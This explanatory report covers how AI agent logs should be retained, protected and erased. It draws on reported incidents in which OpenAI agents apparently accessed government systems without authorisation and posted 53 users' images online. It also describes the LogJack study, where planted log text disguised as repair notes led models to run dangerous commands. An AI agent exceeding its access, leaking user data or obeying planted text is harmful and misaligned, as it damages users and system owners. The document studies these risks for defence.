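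Searching old records on this scale is expensive. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the review covers 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI is using AI systems to help it work back month by month, and has notified more than 100 organisations. On September 29 it found that its agents had also visited a New South Wales government site in June and obtained non-public data about past bushfires. It told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026).

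In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised both for the access and for its handling of the response, and it apologised again at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic told the same hearing that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. A company that had erased its transcripts would have had little basis for such a statement.

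### Fifty-three images without owners

OpenAI's agents had also posted images from ChatGPT users on the internet. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported the disclosure on September 25. OpenAI had counted 53 images, which the agents had uploaded to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. The sites have since removed most of the images.

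OpenAI uses some consumer data for training. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* explains that the company first tries to remove names, contact information and metadata so that nobody can easily trace an image to a user. As a result, OpenAI couldn't warn the people whose images its agents had posted. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with those people.

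A record of each image's owner would have let OpenAI send 53 warnings. It would also have given the owners' names to anyone who broke into the training data. If OpenAI had deleted the images instead of keeping them for training, its agents could not have posted them. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people, so nobody outside the company can judge how much the missing warnings matter.

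### Stored conversations as a target

An intruder who gains access to a log can read thousands of conversations without having to mislead a model. Intruders stole Together AI's stored prompts in this way. Erasing the prompts earlier would have limited that theft, but it would not have helped in the case the Dragos study found, where prompts were copied as they arrived.

A log can also leak when an honest person opens it. The security firm PromptArmor found this flaw in the page where developers read stored conversations from applications built on OpenAI's platform. Planted text could make a model's reply include an image of the kind used in EchoLeak. If the application flagged that reply for review, the page would load the image when the developer opened the log, completing a leak that might otherwise have failed. PromptArmor said OpenAI had confirmed the flaw and was working on a fix. A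 safer log viewer would display stored replies as plain text and load nothing from outside.

Records can be sensitive even if they contain no conversations. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used for its developer website. OpenAI said the attacker may have obtained details including names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. BeyondMachines reports that the attacker got no chats or passwords. However, a list of names and email addresses is useful for sending convincing fake emails. In a tender, B could work out how many rivals it had from a list of the files the assistant had opened.

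### The order to preserve deleted chats

A court can also stop a company from deleting its records when it planned to. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers wanted to search the logs for signs that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

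OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats under the order ended on September 26, 2025, but the company had to keep the data it had already preserved. A later order in the same litigation led to the disclosure of more than 20 million chat logs. The preservation order did not cover business customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had stored none of their content.

For the manufacturer, a promise to delete bids after 30 days therefore holds only if no court orders them kept longer. If the provider erases a bid before any order arrives, the order can't recover it. Encryption doesn't offer the same protection, since a court can order whoever has the key to decrypt the bid.

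### Planted text in logs

Nobody can read 50 petabytes, so investigators rely on AI systems, as METR did with the records of the Hugging Face attack. But logs contain text from outsiders, and that text can mislead the models that read the logs. Shah (2026) tested this in *LogJack* with models that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems. When a user's input causes an error, the software often copies that input into the error message and saves the message in a log, so an attacker may be able to plant text there without special access.

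Shah prepared 42 logs and similar records, of which 32 contained a planted command and 10 were harmless. Eight models read each record five times, using tools that intercepted dangerous commands instead of running them. When the prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems, the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one in 86.2% of trials with Llama 3.3 70B, 52.5% with GPT-4o and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Telling the models to report their findings without making repairs cut the rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still followed the planted command in 30% of trials.

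The planted text worked best when it looked like a routine repair note that cited an internal procedure. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but followed one disguised attack in all five. Microsoft's detector caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log format.

Spotting an attack didn't guarantee safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected planted text in 72% of trials, but it attempted other dangerous commands in 19% of them. It attempted none with the harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted dangerous commands in 16% of trials with planted text and 18% with harmless records, so an agent allowed to act on what it reads in a log can do damage without any attacker.

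Shah worked alone, wrote all the records by hand and identified dangerous commands with unvalidated text patterns. The tests, run in April 2026, included models that were already old and did not cover any commercial debugging product. They also measured what the models tried to do, whereas an investigator may worry more about what a model concludes. For example, B's email could include a claim that the message had already passed a security review. Removing the reviewing model's tools, as Shah recommends, would prevent harmful commands but not a wrong verdict. The map-reduce pattern would at least confine the error to one session, and people could check a random sample of the sessions the model had cleared.

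### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

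The Act's duties for its listed high-risk uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July delayed them to December 2, 2027, and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. Comparing pump bids is not on the list, so the purchasing assistant probably has no logging duty under the Act. The manufacturer would have that duty from December 2027 if it used a similar assistant to rank job applicants.

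The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can often ask for erasure. A legal duty to keep the data, or a need for it in a legal claim, can override such a request. The regulation doesn't set a fixed time limit, so the manufacturer needs a reason for keeping each kind of entry in its log and a date on which that reason expires. These rules protect the name of A's sales manager but generally not A's price, which is a trade secret rather than personal data. A would have to protect its price through a contract.

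The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Act requires a record of events but, for most systems, doesn't require the log to contain whole documents. An organisation may be able to satisfy both laws by keeping the event records for six months and the documents for a much shorter time.

### Keeping part of the record

The harness could log metadata without content: the buyer's identity, the file names, the recipient, the message length and the policy decision. An investigator could then tell that A's bid and B's email had been in the same context before a 400-word message went to B, but not whether the message contained A's price.

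A hash of the message would let the investigator confirm that a copy from the mail server was genuine. Hashing the price alone would not keep it secret, because anyone with the log could hash all million possible prices and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this if the key is stored separately from the log.

The manufacturer can also keep content and metadata for different lengths of time. If the number of conversations is steady, keeping their content for 30 days instead of 180 cuts the amount an intruder could copy at one time by five-sixths. The manufacturer could keep metadata for a year and exempt the content of any session that raises an alarm from deletion. In the Medicare case, a year of metadata could have led OpenAI to the portal, but OpenAI would have needed the content to tell the agency which files its agent had read.

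Encryption with a split key makes the content harder to misuse while it exists. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the log's owner treats the key as a number K, picks a random number a and gives three people one share each:

s₁ = K + a, s₂ = K + 2a, s₃ = K + 3a.

Any two shares are enough to recover the key. For example, 2s₁ − s₂ = K. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so one share alone is consistent with every possible key.

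The manufacturer's security officer, an outside auditor and a lawyer for the suppliers could each hold a share of the decryption key. The manufacturer couldn't browse the losing bids on its own, and a thief who copied the log would need two of the shares to read it. With public-key encryption, the harness can add entries without being able to read old ones. When the retention period ends, two of the three holders can make the log permanently unreadable by destroying their shares, provided nobody has kept a copy of the key.

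OpenAI could have used the same method to keep a sealed list of the people who uploaded the training images, and opened it only to warn them. But the list would have made the images less anonymous, and a court could have ordered its holders to open it for another purpose.

With aggregate analysis, the company could keep even less. It could record how many messages the assistant sent and how many the filter flagged each week, then delete the individual entries. A sudden rise would prompt an investigation of the current week, but the totals wouldn't identify anyone affected by an earlier leak. Small totals can also reveal individuals. If only one supplier received a message that week, a total of one describes that supplier, so the company should publish totals only for larger groups.

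Providers that offer zero data retention agreements compromise by reserving exceptions for abuse. Even under such an agreement, OpenAI may keep an image for human review if a scanner flags it as possible child sexual abuse material, according to its developer documentation. Anthropic's terms let it keep the results of its safety classifiers. These exceptions help a provider notice a customer who repeatedly misuses the service.

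Exceptions to erasure also give outsiders some influence over what the provider keeps. If B's email contained forbidden material, a broad exception might cause the provider to save the entire context, including A's bid. An exception that covers only the flagged passage would avoid this, but the reviewer would have less context for judging it.

### Choosing for one deployment

An assistant that can only answer "A", "B" or "C" once per tender leaves little to reconstruct, so its operator could run it as an attested stateless service, keep a count of the answers and erase everything else. An agent that sends email or browses the web is different, because it can harm people who don't know it exists. Australian officials learned of the Medicare visit only because OpenAI had kept its records. The manufacturer also needs to know how long it usually takes to discover a leak, since content it deletes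 sooner won't be available to investigators.

The manufacturer could test a proposed policy before adopting it. Its staff would leak an invented price in a practice tender, then let the deletion schedule run for as long as a real leak usually takes to discover. Investigators would use the remaining log to try to work out what had leaked, how, and to whom. A second team would treat the same log as stolen and try to work out the bidders' prices. If the investigators succeed and the second team fails, the policy suits that deployment. If both succeed, the manufacturer should remove some content or split the key and run the exercise again. If the investigators fail, it has to keep more of the record or take away the tool whose misuse they couldn't trace.
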